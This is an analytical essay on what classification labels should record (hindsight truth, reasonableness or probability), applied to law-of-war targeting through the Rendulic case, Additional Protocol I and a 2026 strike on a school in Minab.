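# Ex ante reasonableness or hindsight truth: choosing what classification labels record

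## What a label can record: the facts, or what could reasonably be concluded

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, shadows on an X-ray into tumours and harmless tissue, or vehicles seen from the air into military and civilian. Most classifiers learn from examples that somebody has already marked with the answer, called the label. Hardly anyone argues about what a spam label should record. Categories that carry legal or moral weight are harder, because people have to apply them before they know all the facts and are judged for it afterwards. The label can record what later turned out to be true of the case or what a reasonable person could have concluded at the time, and the two do not always match.

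Suppose an army unit watches a covered truck leave a known weapons depot at two in the morning and drive without lights along a track that fighters used for their last three rocket deliveries. The officer asks a second analyst for an independent view and waits twenty minutes for a better camera angle, which shows long metal tubes under the tarpaulin. The officer concludes that the truck is military and orders a strike. The tubes were in fact irrigation pipes, and the driver was a farmer who had sheltered at the depot from shelling and kept his lights off to avoid more.

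Months later, someone enters the strike in a dataset and must mark a single field "military" or "civilian". The truck carried pipes, so "civilian" is correct if the field records what the truck was, but "military" is correct if it records what the evidence supported, because few careful officers would have read that evidence differently.

### Classifiers, labels and errors

A classifier learns from training labels by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. Developers then run the finished classifier on cases they held back and count how often its answers agree with the test labels. Both sets of labels usually come from the same labelling process, so the choice of what they record determines both what the classifier learns and what counts as a mistake.

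Many classifiers produce a probability, say 0.85 that the truck is military, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as belonging to the category. With a threshold of 0.8, that truck counts as military, but a truck at 0.75 does not. A false positive is a case that the classifier puts in the category but that the test data labels as outside it. A false negative is a case that the classifier leaves out but that the test data labels as inside it. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Whether a result is an error depends on the label. If a classifier calls the farmer's truck military, the result is a false positive when the label is "civilian" and correct when the label is "military".

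A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases it gives probability p, a share p belong to the category. Of the trucks that a calibrated classifier gives a 0.85 probability of being military, about 85 in 100 are military and 15 are not, so one farmer's truck at 0.85 is not evidence of bad calibration. A classifier can be calibrated without being useful. If half of all trucks are military, a program that gives every truck 0.5 is calibrated but cannot distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

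### Three kinds of label

A hindsight label records what the case later turned out to be. For the farmer's truck, it is "civilian". A reasonableness label records whether a reasonable decision-maker could have put the case in a given category on the information available at the time. For the truck and the category "military", it is "yes". A belief label records how probable the category was, or how harmful an action was likely to be, on that same information, but not whether the decision was reasonable. For the truck, it might be a 0.85 probability of "military".

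It is tempting to see only two options here, the truth and the view from the time. But a probability and a verdict are different records, even when both come from the same file on the same night. To get from one to the other somebody has to supply a threshold, and the threshold depends on what will follow. A probability of 0.6 may be plenty for stopping the truck and looking inside, and nowhere near enough for bombing it. Two assessors can agree on 0.6 and split over the verdict. They can also agree on the verdict while one of them had 0.85 in mind and the other 0.99, and a bare yes erases that difference. Anyone who has the 0.85 can apply whatever threshold they like later, whereas nobody can recover the 0.85 from the yes. (The number may still fall short of a full verdict. A rule that also asks whether the officer took the trouble to verify needs a record of the trouble taken.)

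A reasonableness label records what could reasonably be concluded, so "military" and "civilian" can both get a yes for the same truck if careful people could have concluded either. A dataset builder who reads a yes for one as a no for the other introduces a mistake. That inference is valid for hindsight labels, because the truck is in fact either military or civilian.

A belief label that covers harms as well as benefits records an expected value. In *What We Together Do* (1988), the moral philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example of an act with a 50% chance of saving twenty people and a 20% chance of causing five deaths. Its expected goodness is (0.5 × 20) − (0.2 × 5) = 9 lives. A belief label would record 9 even if the act saved nobody and five people died.

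Epistemology, the study of knowledge, has the same divide between verdicts and degrees. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that epistemologists have typically treated belief as all or nothing, while Bayesians give every proposition a credence, a number from 0 to 1 that should fit the evidence. Devitt then imagines a drone that uses credences to navigate and interpret its video feed, but switches to the stricter standard of knowledge before it targets anyone with lethal intent. The drone's developers might well want belief labels for flying and verdicts for targeting.

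### True or false, reasonable or unreasonable

A conclusion can be true or false, and it can be reasonable or unreasonable, which gives four possible cases. In each case below, an officer has concluded that a truck is military.

| | The conclusion was true | The conclusion was false |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable on the information available | The depot, the dark drive and the tubes are as described, and the tubes are rockets. | Everything looks the same, and the tubes are irrigation pipes. |
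| Unreasonable on the information available | The officer sees an ordinary truck on a road at noon, has a hunch, and there are rockets on board. | The officer has the same hunch about an ordinary truck at noon, and it is full of melons. |

The hindsight label depends only on the column and the reasonableness label only on the row, so they agree on the rockets that anyone would have suspected and the melons that nobody should have suspected. They differ on the irrigation pipes, which are a reasonable error (a conclusion that was false but justified by the information available at the time of the decision), and on the rockets found on a hunch. How much the choice of label matters in a given dataset depends on how many cases fall in those two cells, which will be few if the evidence is nearly always clear.

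Decision-time information means the facts that count as available to the decision-maker when the decision was made, including those a reasonable search would have found, whether or not the decision-maker considered them. Suppose the officer bombed the truck on a whim, without ever opening the surveillance file. The reasonableness label for "military" is still yes, because a reasonable officer with that file could have concluded that the truck was military. Assessing the officer requires a separate record of how the officer reasoned.

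Devitt's analysis of combatants and civilians helps to distinguish the facts from what could reasonably be concluded. It uses the dominant Western definition of knowledge, justified true belief. A combatant knows that a person is a civilian if the identification is accurate, the combatant believes it is accurate, and the combatant is justified in believing so. A hindsight label records whether the identification was accurate, and a reasonableness label comes close to recording whether believing it was justified. Neither records whether the combatant believed it. Devitt describes a case in which only the belief is missing. Good intelligence shows that someone is a civilian, but the soldier distrusts the channel it came through and suspects the person has a rifle under their jacket.

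Devitt's chapter gives an example of a lucky guess. A soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, helping a person and concludes that the person is a civilian. The soldier is right, but only by accident, because the charity also helps fighters and its presence is poor evidence that someone is a civilian. Devitt concludes that the protection of civilians should not rest on such accidents, which is a reason to be wary of any record that counts them as successes.

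Devitt's scheme handles reasonable errors less neatly. In the "False Belief" case, a soldier takes a fighter for a civilian without adequate grounds, so the belief is unjustified as well as false. Yet Devitt's explanations for the mistake include the fighter wearing no uniform, travelling with a child or feeding false signals to intelligence networks, and these tricks could fool a careful soldier too. Devitt describes a justified error elsewhere, in a passage about weapons already in flight. A child walks into the targeted building after the launch, and Devitt attributes the result to unforeseen uncertainty, not incompetence. Later in the chapter, Devitt treats wartime errors as manageable so long as the combatants did their best to follow the law and could not have foreseen what happened.

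Neither label reveals the problem in another of Devitt's cases. A soldier in a tank is aiming at a lawful target when a previously reliable data feed shows people walking in front of the building. An adversary has planted the images, but by coincidence, civilians really are walking past. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, in which a belief is true and justified but still does not seem to be knowledge. The hindsight and reasonableness labels for "civilian" are both yes, so the entry looks like a success even though the feed was compromised.

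### The ethical distinction behind the table

Parfit's 1988 draft applies the distinction between the table's rows and columns to right action. An act is objectively right if it is what one ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what one ought to do given what one has reason to believe at the time. If I have every reason to think that my act will save your life, and it kills you, the act was subjectively right and objectively wrong. According to *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Parfit's later book *On What Matters* distinguishes acts that are wrong in a fact-relative sense from acts that are wrong in an evidence-relative sense, and adds a belief-relative sense for what the person actually believed. Despite its name, a belief label goes with the evidence-relative sense, because it records what the information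 made probable, regardless of who believed it. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarizes the book's doctor examples, which fit the table. One doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to save the patient, but it kills the patient. Another gives a treatment that is almost certain to kill, on the unjustified belief that it will help, and the patient lives.

The right act on the evidence can be one that is certain to be wrong on the facts. The standard example comes from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, and Sepielli quotes it in full in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.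 She should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. If a thousand such patients were labelled with the drug that would in fact have been best, some labels would be B, the rest would be C, and none would be A, the drug a responsible doctor would give. Parfit's draft has an example with the same structure, but with numbers. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, with even odds. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B; closing the second does the reverse; closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers saved are five, five and nine, so the right choice is to close the third gate, but it would never be the best gate in hindsight. Hindsight labels of where the miners were, collected over many floods, could still be used to estimate the odds.

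Philosophers disagree about which of these standards determines what a person is obliged to do. In *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, Spelman (2017) distinguishes three views of what obligations depend on: the facts (objectivism), the evidence (prospectivism) or the person's beliefs (subjectivism). Spelman defends subjectivism but keeps a separate term, "moral bestness", for acts that were in fact best. Parfit gives objective rightness priority in theory but "little practical importance", arguing that people who are deciding, or assigning blame, should go by what there was reason to believe. Similarly, under the Rendulic rule in the law of war, a commander's decision is judged on the situation as it reasonably appeared at the time. A dataset builder can leave the dispute about obligation open, but has to choose which question labellers will answer and write it into their instructions.

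### Why this is not label noise

Engineers use the term "label noise" when some labels are wrong, for example because a tired annotator clicked the wrong box or could not tell a rocket from a pipe. A common remedy is to ask several people and take the majority vote, which works if they all answer the same question and do not all make the same mistakes.

If seven people label the farmer's truck, four from photographs of the wreckage and three from the surveillance log, and none of them makes a mistake, the vote is four to three for "civilian". If one person moves from the wreckage to the log, the vote becomes four to three for "military", although the truck is the same and still nobody has made a mistake. Adding labellers would not help, since the result would still depend on how many of them had each task. Showing everyone the wreckage and asking what was reasonable would not be enough either,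 because hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how foreseeable it was, would pull the answers towards "civilian".

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that developers treat as correct. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that one task can have several ground truths, depending on what people observe, how they define the categories and who does the labelling. They also argue that some disagreement among labellers cannot count as error, although some comes from inattention or lack of expertise.

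Two examples show how a label about the evidence can be mistaken for a label about the facts. A catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were images of the spot from before and after the impact. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because the dataset had no earlier image of the spot. A widely used collection of mushroom descriptions, with labels taken from a field guide, put every mushroom of unknown edibility under "poisonous". That label is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but it is a guess about whether the mushroom is poisonous. Since the dataset does not record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility, a researcher who trains on it today cannot tell which "poisonous" entries are in fact poisonous.

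## What the law asks: the Rendulic rule and the reasonable commander

Labeling a legal category should start with the rule it comes from, because that rule may already settle what the label has to record. Whether an attack violates a ban on targeting civilian objects could depend on what the object was, what the attacker could reasonably conclude, or how hard the attacker tried to find out. In the law of war, the usual authority for judging a decision as it looked at the time is the 1948 criminal case behind the Rendulic rule, though its facts fit the rule less well than its reputation suggests.

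### The burning of Finnmark

In the autumn of 1944 Lothar Rendulic commanded the German 20th Mountain Army, whose troops stood along Finland's eastern frontier. On 3 September Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the Germans fourteen days to leave, a deadline they could not meet. According to the judgment, reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), two of the army's three corps had to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of poor roads. In the middle of October Germany recalled the army's four best mountain divisions, roughly halving its strength. The Soviet troops pursuing it were excellent, and they had open land routes and ships that could land them behind the German lines. Rendulic knew little about their plans because the cold and the short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

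On 29 October Rendulic ordered the destruction of all houses in the region and the forced evacuation of everyone who lived there. German troops burned villages and isolated farms throughout Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, and in parts of neighbouring Troms. They blew up bridges and roads and wrecked the ports. The Soviet pursuit that the Germans had expected did not come.

American prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Rendulic with wanton destruction. Article 23(g) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war demand it, and Rendulic pleaded that they had seemed to. The judges accepted that the record contained evidence that the destruction had been unnecessary, and that the facts in retrospect could well support that conclusion. "But we are obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant," they wrote. They noted that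 a general cannot know an enemy's numbers, equipment, fighting spirit or plans, and they pointed to gun emplacements and foxholes, still visible in the ground, as signs that the Germans had expected an attack. The judges held that conditions as they then appeared were enough for Rendulic to "honestly conclude that urgent military necessity warranted the decision", and they acquitted him on this part of the case. They convicted him on the other three counts, which included the murder of civilians, and sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

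The tribunal answered both questions a labeller might face. It found that, in hindsight, the danger "did not actually exist", but that a commander could conclude that it did from the information available in October 1944. The judges decided the criminal charge on the second answer and declined to rule on whether the necessity had been real.

The judges' test is less clear-cut than later summaries of it. The word "honestly" refers to what Rendulic actually believed, which a reasonableness label does not record. But the judges also asked whether the facts would justify the action after a commander had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities", which is closer to a reasonableness test. Elsewhere in the judgment, they refused to let generals plead ignorance of reports that had reached their headquarters. A recent summary by Nobuo Hayashi, a specialist, quotes the passage once with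 "reasonably conclude" and once, correctly, with "honestly conclude", so anyone who writes labelling instructions from this case should copy the test from the judgment itself.

### An acquittal that has aged badly

Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarizes the findings of *Honest Errors?*, a volume on the case by historians, lawyers and ethicists that Hayashi edited with Carola Lingaas. The most damaging finding is that Rendulic probably never held the belief on which the tribunal acquitted him. Documents from the time show that he thought some destruction was necessary, but not burning the whole region or removing everyone in it. That plan seems to have come from Josef Terboven, Hitler's commissioner in occupied Norway, who feared what a liberated north would mean for the regime and wanted no population left there.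 Rendulic had earlier declined to support even a voluntary evacuation, and his staff saw the plan as a distraction from the retreat. Hitler approved it on 28 October, and Rendulic passed the order down the next day.

The tribunal hardly tested the claim. The prosecutors did not ask why the destruction was as thorough where the threat was small as where it was great, or press the evidence of political motives. The judges took Rendulic's account of the military situation at face value. They never established what was known, or could have been known, at particular places and dates, and never explained what made the conditions "sufficient".

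According to the trial transcript for 3 February 1948, published by Harvard Law School (1948), the prosecution did argue that none of Rendulic's troops had seen a Russian for more than a week when he gave the order, and that he knew the Russians would probably not cross the river Tana. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the chronology in Hayashi's summary, which has Soviet troops reaching Kirkenes on 25 October and fighting the Germans near the Tana in early November. The second is harder to dismiss, and the judges did not address it in their published reasons on Finnmark. Another Nuremberg court, the International Military Tribunal, had found Rendulic's superior Alfred Jodl guilty on the same facts 500 days earlier, according to *The Inclusion of Finnmark’s Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, a chapter of the volume.

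Part of the trouble was that the judges gave one verdict on a very large decision. The devastation and evacuations lasted from October 1944 to February 1945, as another chapter, *Occupied Norway 1940–1945*, records, and the threat changed during that time. By late November Rendulic had less and less reason to expect an invasion from the east, though he still faced other threats, including landings from the sea. A careful officer might have had good reason to blow up a harbour near the front in October but none to burn a farmhouse in Troms in January. A labeller would need a separate entry for each place and date, because a single "necessary" for the whole province would hide the cases people argue about.

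The legal basis was also thin. Sean Watts, who wrote the volume's chapter on the origins of the rule, found that the judges never identified a source in international law for the ban on second-guessing. They appealed in general terms to the customs of civilized nations and warned against putting the law in "a formalistic strait-jacket".

Watts nonetheless regards the Rendulic rule as well settled, because states have since written treaty provisions that allow for honest errors, put the rule into their military manuals, and taught it to their forces. Its authority therefore no longer depends on whether Rendulic told the truth. Hayashi thinks a similar rule would have emerged from another case if not this one, since commanders always decide on incomplete information. That seems right, but Finnmark is still a poor example of a reasonable error, because Rendulic may not have held the belief he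 claimed. A guide for labellers would do better with a case in which the decision-maker did hold the belief in question.

The modern rule is also stricter than the word "honestly" suggests, because on the volume's reading an error must be both honest and reasonable. A commander who sincerely believes something absurd gets no protection, and neither does one who could have given good reasons but did not believe them. An attacker who fails to check the available information acts unreasonably. A reasonableness label records only one of these two requirements. If the historians are right, a file on Finnmark would need three entries: whether the danger existed (no), whether a reasonable general could have feared it (arguably yes, for some places and weeks), and whether Rendulic thought it called for what he did (no).

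### The treaty rules

The main modern text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many states attached declarations about how they understood it, which are reproduced in the Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Canada declared that a commander's decision cannot be judged on information that "has subsequently come to light". Germany ruled out judgement "on the basis of hindsight". Australia, Austria, Belgium, Algeria and Egypt made similar declarations, as did Britain, whose text appears in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). The states describe the permitted information differently. Austria counts what was "actually available", Britain what was "reasonably available", and Belgium only what it was feasible for the commander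 to obtain.

These declarations are about judging decisions. They do not make every term in the Protocol depend on what someone believed, and different provisions call for different records.

| Provision | What it turns on | Record that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52(2): a military objective contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it offers a definite advantage | What the object was and how the enemy used or meant to use it | Hindsight label |
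| Article 57(2)(a)(i): attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target | What the attackers did to find out | A list of the checks made and the checks possible |
| Articles 50(1) and 52(3): in case of doubt, presume civilian status or use | How much doubt remained | Belief label, with a threshold |
| Article 51(5)(b): no attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Harm and advantage expected beforehand | Belief label for the expected effects, reasonableness label for "excessive" |

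A hindsight label under Article 52(2) still describes the target at the moment of the attack, since the treaty refers to the circumstances "ruling at the time". The label can reflect information learned later, but only information about the circumstances at that moment. If soldiers move into a school a week after a strike, their arrival does not make it a military objective at the time of the strike.

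Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article gives a numerical threshold for doubt, and states disagree about how much is enough. Britain declared that the presumption for persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. If a man on a roof is a fighter with probability 0.8, one assessor may treat the one-in-five chance that he is a civilian as doubt and answer "civilian", while another who follows the British declaration may not find the doubt substantial and answer "fighter". A dataset that mixes verdicts from several armies should therefore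 record which reading each assessor applied.

Criminal law also considers the accused's state of mind. Under Article 32(1) of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article does not mention reasonableness. Hayashi argues that the court should use the reasonable-commander standard to require that the mistake be reasonable, so that wilful blindness could not serve as a defence. A labeller should treat this as a proposal for how judges should apply the article, not as part of its text.

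The law has also not settled how much carelessness makes a mistake criminal. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, show that several international courts have found criminal intent where an attacker was reckless, meaning aware of a serious risk and willing to run it. Hathaway and Khan read the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness, but do not accept that it sets the standard for international criminal law in general. A reasonableness label cannot separate a reckless attacker from a negligent one, who should have seen the risk but did not, because the label is “no” for both.

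### Who the reasonable commander is

Lawyers usually test reasonableness by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded or done in the same circumstances. The phrase "reasonable military commander" goes back at least to the 1970s, although some credit it to a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Jeutner (2024), in *Empathy at War*, argues that this test differs from asking whether an act was reasonable. An assessor can judge an act from outside by weighing the reasons for and against it, but asking what a reasonable commander would have done makes the assessor imagine being in the commander's position. In Jeutner's view, the test exists to bring about that change of perspective.

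The judgment then depends a good deal on whom the assessor imagines as the reasonable commander. Rendulic complained in his memoirs about having to justify himself to people who admitted they had no idea of war. A panel of officers might have understood the retreat better, but might also have forgiven the burning more readily. Hayashi's account of Jeutner's chapter raises the question whether the imagined person should be a soldier at all, or someone who also draws on the experience of the civilians under attack. It also matters whether that person acts for one state and may put its civilians first, or must treat all civilians alike. Jeutner cites psychological research in which people with more power were less likely to take another person's perspective. That is a difficulty for a test based on someone with the power to order an air strike.

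For a labeller, "reasonable" is therefore an incomplete instruction. Two panels could read the same file, imagine different reasonable commanders and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. A smaller problem is that "would have concluded" suggests one right answer. The Hostage judges wrote that Rendulic "could" conclude as he did, and a reasonableness label follows that wording.

### Does a reasonable mistake break the rule?

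The basic rule of the law of targeting is distinction, which requires attackers to direct their operations only against military objectives. If the officer who bombed the farmer's truck had checked everything that could be checked, the officer would not be a war criminal. It is much less clear whether the strike broke the rule and the officer has an excuse, or whether the officer's reasonable belief meant that there was no breach.

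Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds it startling how little lawyers have written about this. In practice, investigators tend to ask whether the attackers took proper precautions, and if they did not, that usually decides the case. After American aircraft hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the failure to take all feasible precautions supported a finding that the attack breached both the duty of precaution and the rule of distinction. The dispute is only about errors made despite proper precautions.

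In an example from Pacholska, a base near the front line has a defence system that can detect approaching people. Fighters attack a nearby village, and the villagers flee towards the base after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves. The system identifies them as a possible threat. They ignore the lights and loudspeaker warnings, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorizes fire. Every villager is a civilian. If no further check was feasible, did the commander's state break the law?

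Some scholars say that attacking civilians by honest and reasonable mistake still breaches the rule of distinction, because the rule is about facts. They note that the treaty uses the word "wilfully" to define the grave breach of attacking civilians, which is a war crime, but includes no mental element in the basic rule. They argue that the drafters would have added one if they had wanted the basic rule to depend on intent. Others reply that nobody can "direct" an attack against civilians without some intention to do so, and that an honest and reasonable mistake removes that intention.

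Pacholska cautiously sides with the second group. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to have ruled on a state's responsibility for breaches of the law of war, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States officially interpret the rule as requiring intent. Pacholska calls this support modest, and it may be even weaker in the case of the farmer's truck. The shelling case concerned property damage, and nobody had shown what the gunners were aiming at, whereas the officer aimed at the truck and hit it. The High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision. Payments to victims prove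 little either way, because states often pay without admitting liability even when the violation is obvious.

The Hostage case also does not settle whether the defendant's act was lawful or only excusable, because it was a criminal trial and a judge can find a defendant "guilty of no criminal act" in both situations. Pacholska therefore invokes the Rendulic rule with the proviso that it applies outside criminal law.

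The general law of state responsibility does not usually require fault, which might seem to support the view that distinction is about facts. The CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, gives the example of countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes in response to another state's wrong. A state that responds to a cyberattack by retaliating against the wrong country may be responsible for a wrongful act, even if it believed its own assessment. Pacholska replies that a state is responsible only for breaching an obligation, so we must first establish what the obligation requires. If distinction forbids only attacks made without a reasonable belief, then the villagers' deaths breach no obligation and the state is not responsible for them.

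A state that breaches international law owes full reparation, which can mean compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. If the strike on the truck was a breach, the farmer's family has a claim against the state even if the officer is excused; otherwise, any payment is at the state's discretion. Hathaway and Khan add that a state may have a duty to prevent repeated errors even when no individual is criminally responsible for them. They studied more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian casualties and treat many such "mistakes" as products of a faulty system. An analyst looking for such patterns needs to know which targets were in fact civilian, regardless of what anyone could have concluded beforehand.

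The trucks from the earlier table show what the labels must record under each view. The entries cover only distinction, but an officer who acts on a hunch also breaks the duty to verify under Article 57.

| Case | If distinction turns on the facts | If a reasonable belief satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, rockets on board | No breach | No breach |
| Strong evidence, irrigation pipes | Breach, and the officer has an excuse | No breach |
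| A hunch, rockets on board | No breach | No breach |
| A hunch, melons on board | Breach | Breach |

If distinction depends on the facts, the hindsight label alone identifies the breaches, and the reasonableness label shows which of those breaches the officer can excuse. If a reasonable belief satisfies the rule, an attack is a breach only if the target was civilian and it was unreasonable to conclude that it was military. The second view still needs the hindsight label. A dataset builder who adopted this view and kept only reasonableness labels would record the attack on the rockets found on a hunch as an attack on a civilian object, although the rockets were a military objective.

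A stricter rule would make the reasonableness label sufficient. Dill (2019), in *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?*, asks whether attackers must take all the steps a reasonable observer would think sufficient to establish that a target is military, and hold their fire if they cannot. Article 57 requires only what is feasible, which may be less. Suppose cloud hides a compound, no aircraft can fly lower, and the attack cannot wait. The commander has done everything feasible and still does not know who is inside. Article 57 sets no minimum level of knowledge, so on its own it would not forbid the strike.

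For persons, Dill finds the missing duty in Article 50(1). If doubt makes someone a civilian in law, an attacker must be reasonably certain before firing, and compliance depends on the attacker's deliberation, not on who died. An attacker who fired without that certainty would then break the rule even if the target was a fighter, and an assessor would need only a reasonableness label for "fighter". For objects, Dill concludes that attackers may proceed if they are still unsure after every feasible check. Article 52(3) seems to narrow that gap for houses and schools, but it helps less with objects that soldiers and civilians both use, such as trucks and bridges. Lawyers also disagree about what "feasible" requires, including how much risk troops must accept to verify a target and whether an army has to buy the surveillance equipment that would make verification possible.

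Since the dispute is open, it is safest to store the hindsight label and the reasonableness label in separate fields. A lawyer can then work out the breaches on either view. Nobody could tell from a single field marked "unlawful" which view the labeller took.

Outsiders often cannot fill in both fields. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, observes that campaigners and UN bodies rarely see an army's targeting files, so they tend to judge attacks by their effects. The trial judges in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina came close to doing the same. They treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as unlawful attacks, and inferred a culpable intent although these shells were only about 4.5% of the total. Military lawyers objected that this was judgement by results, and the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard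 in 2012. The distances were good evidence of where the shells fell, but much weaker evidence of what the gunners had aimed at or what a reasonable gunner could have expected.

### Categories that are themselves justified beliefs

A commander can be wrong about whether something is a military objective, but some legal categories have no underlying fact of that kind. In American law, the police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause, which is a stronger basis, to make an arrest. Suppose a witness describes a robber in a green coat with a limp, and ten minutes later an officer two streets away stops a limping man in a green coat. The man turns out to have had nothing to do with the robbery. The label "reasonable suspicion" is still true of the stop, because it describes the grounds the officer had at the time.

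A developer who replaces that label with "charged" or "convicted", perhaps because court records are easier to obtain, changes the category. The resulting classifier may be useful, but the dentist will count as an error and a guilty man stopped for no reason will count as a success. The same applies to a bank's report of suspicious activity.

Later discoveries can still overturn such a label if they concern the evidence it was based on. If it emerges that the officer invented the witness, there was no reasonable suspicion, even if the man was guilty. Outcomes can also cast doubt on a set of labels without proving any single one false. If officers find nothing in 990 of 1,000 stops marked "reasonable suspicion", whoever applied the labels has probably overrated the kind of evidence behind those stops.

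The rule of proportionality in war judges an attack by its expected effects. Article 51(5)(b) forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated". Suppose the information available before a strike supports a one-in-ten chance that twenty civilians are in a building and a nine-in-ten chance that it is empty. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 lives. The strike will kill either nobody or twenty people, and neither result shows that the estimate was wrong. Dill points out that an attacker has to estimate the probability of these effects as well as their size.

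Whether two expected deaths are excessive is a further question, and Dill doubts it has a determinate answer. Lawyers cannot convert civilian lives into progress towards victory, and the law does not let them weigh the justice of the war. Dill cites research in which even people with military expertise agreed only on the easy cases. An assessor can check an estimate of expected deaths against the evidence and, over many strikes, against the death toll, but can check a judgement that those deaths are excessive only against the judgement of other assessors.

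## Deciding what information the label may use

A reasonableness label depends on what the reasonable person is assumed to know. Two assessors can agree about how a careful officer thinks and still disagree about a case, because one considers only the folder on the officer's desk and the other includes what the officer could have learned from a phone call. Whoever defines the label therefore has to decide how much searching it assumes, what period the information covers, and whose information counts. A missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 shows how much the label can change when only the assumed amount of searching changes.

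### Four labels for a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to that base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the two became separate between 2013 and 2016. A fence was built, the watchtowers were removed, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commanders, continued to list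 the school as part of the base.

Suppose a dataset builder has to label this building for the category "military". The answer depends on which information the label uses.

| Information used | What it contained | Label for "military" |
|---|---|---|
| The target database | An entry listing the building as part of the base | Yes |
| What the officers had looked at | That entry and, reportedly, satellite images about seven years old | Yes, with some doubt because of the dates |
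| What a feasible check would have found | A dividing wall, separate entrances, a play area, a school website | No |
| What the building was | A school in session | No (hindsight label) |

The database entry was once correct, but anyone who copies it into a dataset as a record of what the building was in 2026 is using a hindsight label that is a decade out of date.

Only press reports describe what the officers looked at. Just Security cites a New York Times report that staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew up the coordinates from the agency's data without checking that it was current. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times, adds that they used satellite images about seven years old in which the school did not appear. This is puzzling, because images that old would date from about 2019, and commercial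 images from 2018 already showed a football field and brightly painted structures. Perhaps the reported age is wrong, or the officers' images were less sharp than the commercial ones.

A careful officer with only those materials could have concluded that the building was military, since it was next to a real naval base and nothing in the file contradicted the entry. But the age of an image and a database's record of mistakes are also information. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a television documentary that staff routinely warned their seniors about records that had gone years without review. Internal rules required a review every three to five years. If the officers at Central Command knew this too, they had a reason to doubt the entry even with only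 the narrow file.

A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relays Reuters reporting that the school's website had photographs of girls in uniform and that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. No reasonable officer who had checked these sources could have concluded that the building was military.

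Whether these facts belong in the file depends on whether the check was "feasible", the word Article 57 uses. Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that lawyers usually take it to mean practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An army may therefore weigh delay, resources and risk to its troops against the civilians a check could save.

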